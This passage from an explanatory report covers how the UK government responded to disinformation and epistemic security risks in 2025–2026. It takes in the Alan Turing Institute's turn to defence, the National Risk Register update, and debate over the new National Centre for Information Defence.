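In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Alan Turing Institute to make defence and national security the core of its work, and suggested that its future funding could depend on this. The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down. The experts met to invent the four crises that same month.

The turn seems to have had little effect on work on epistemic security. CETaS already studied security, so it fitted the new priorities better than most of the institute. Its two reports came out early the next year, and Stockwell was still publishing on the subject from CETaS in May. But the turn may have influenced how Demos and the Turing divided the work. CETaS concentrated on AI, terrorism and hostile states, while Demos covered local news and asylum housing. A defence institute would struggle to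 justify studying Facebook groups in Dudley, even if such groups determine whether a town riots.

### What the government did

Ministers acted on several of the problems that Demos had raised, but there is no clear evidence that they did so because of its reports. One of the most relevant changes came in August 2025, after pressure over Southport, when national police guidance began to encourage forces to consider releasing the ethnicity and nationality of people charged in high-profile cases. Releasing these details directly addresses the shortage of facts, but it risks implying that ethnicity explains the crime.

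In July 2026 the government added interference in the democratic process to the National Risk Register, its public list of the most serious risks facing the country. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) also announced a public campaign on preparing for emergencies and a 2027 exercise to test the response to hybrid attacks, which can combine methods such as sabotage, hacking and propaganda. These measures are close to the workshop's seventh area, better emergency planning. The exercise could be especially useful if it requires officials to answer a rumour while their own systems are down, but its scenario is secret.

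The preparedness campaign was running by late November, using the question "Are you emergency ready?". *The public want the full truth about the threats they face* (2026), a PoliticsHome opinion article, warned that half-truths could do more harm than good. This fits the evidence on trust, since people who discover that officials played down a danger have a reason to ignore the next message.

The largest step was the National Centre for Information Defence, which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 22 September 2026 to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre could bring together work that several departments now do separately. Demos had asked for clearer responsibility for this work in 2025, but others had too. *The UK Gets Serious About Countering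 Disinformation* (Jankowicz, 2026) traces the idea to a House of Commons inquiry the previous autumn.

Nina Jankowicz expected the backlash to the new centre because she had led the American Disinformation Governance Board, which lasted three weeks in 2022. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called the centre a "Ministry of Truth". She thought the charge baseless but blamed Burnham for inviting it, because he had not explained what the centre would be forbidden to do and had used far-right narratives as his example of what Russia amplifies. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, gave a more substantial reason for suspicion, the record of earlier British units on free speech.

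One way to reduce this danger is to follow France, whose agency, Viginum, acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or similar deception, and doesn't rule on whether individual claims are true. Burnham's centre seems likely to go further, because he also promised to disrupt operations. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told Martin she hoped for an agency accountable to Parliament rather than another small unit inside the Cabinet Office.

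Two months later the centre still had no defined remit, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026). Alliance4Europe, which tracks influence operations, argues that the main problem is slow reaction rather than poor detection. A centre that needed a week to identify the state behind a rumour would be too slow to help in a bank run. When a town hall in Limoges, France, caught fire, the first English-language claim blaming immigrants appeared nine minutes after the first report. During Sweden's 2026 election, X took six days to remove videos from a Russian operation, by which time most of their eventual viewers had already seen them.

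Chatham House's *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) called the centre vital in December but said that Britain also had to make better use of its existing resources. Full Fact had wanted a statutory unit with a broader remit, which would coordinate the response to any serious information incident, with agreed thresholds and regular tests. The broader remit matters because many rumours have no state behind them. Alliance4Europe found that only 6 of the 20 Telegram channels that spread the most riot content after Southport were based in Britain, but a channel based abroad may belong to an extremist or a swindler rather than a government. Experts who advised Crest Advisory warned that more people now spread falsehoods purely for money or influence. The government has not said who will answer those rumours if the centre deals only with hostile states.
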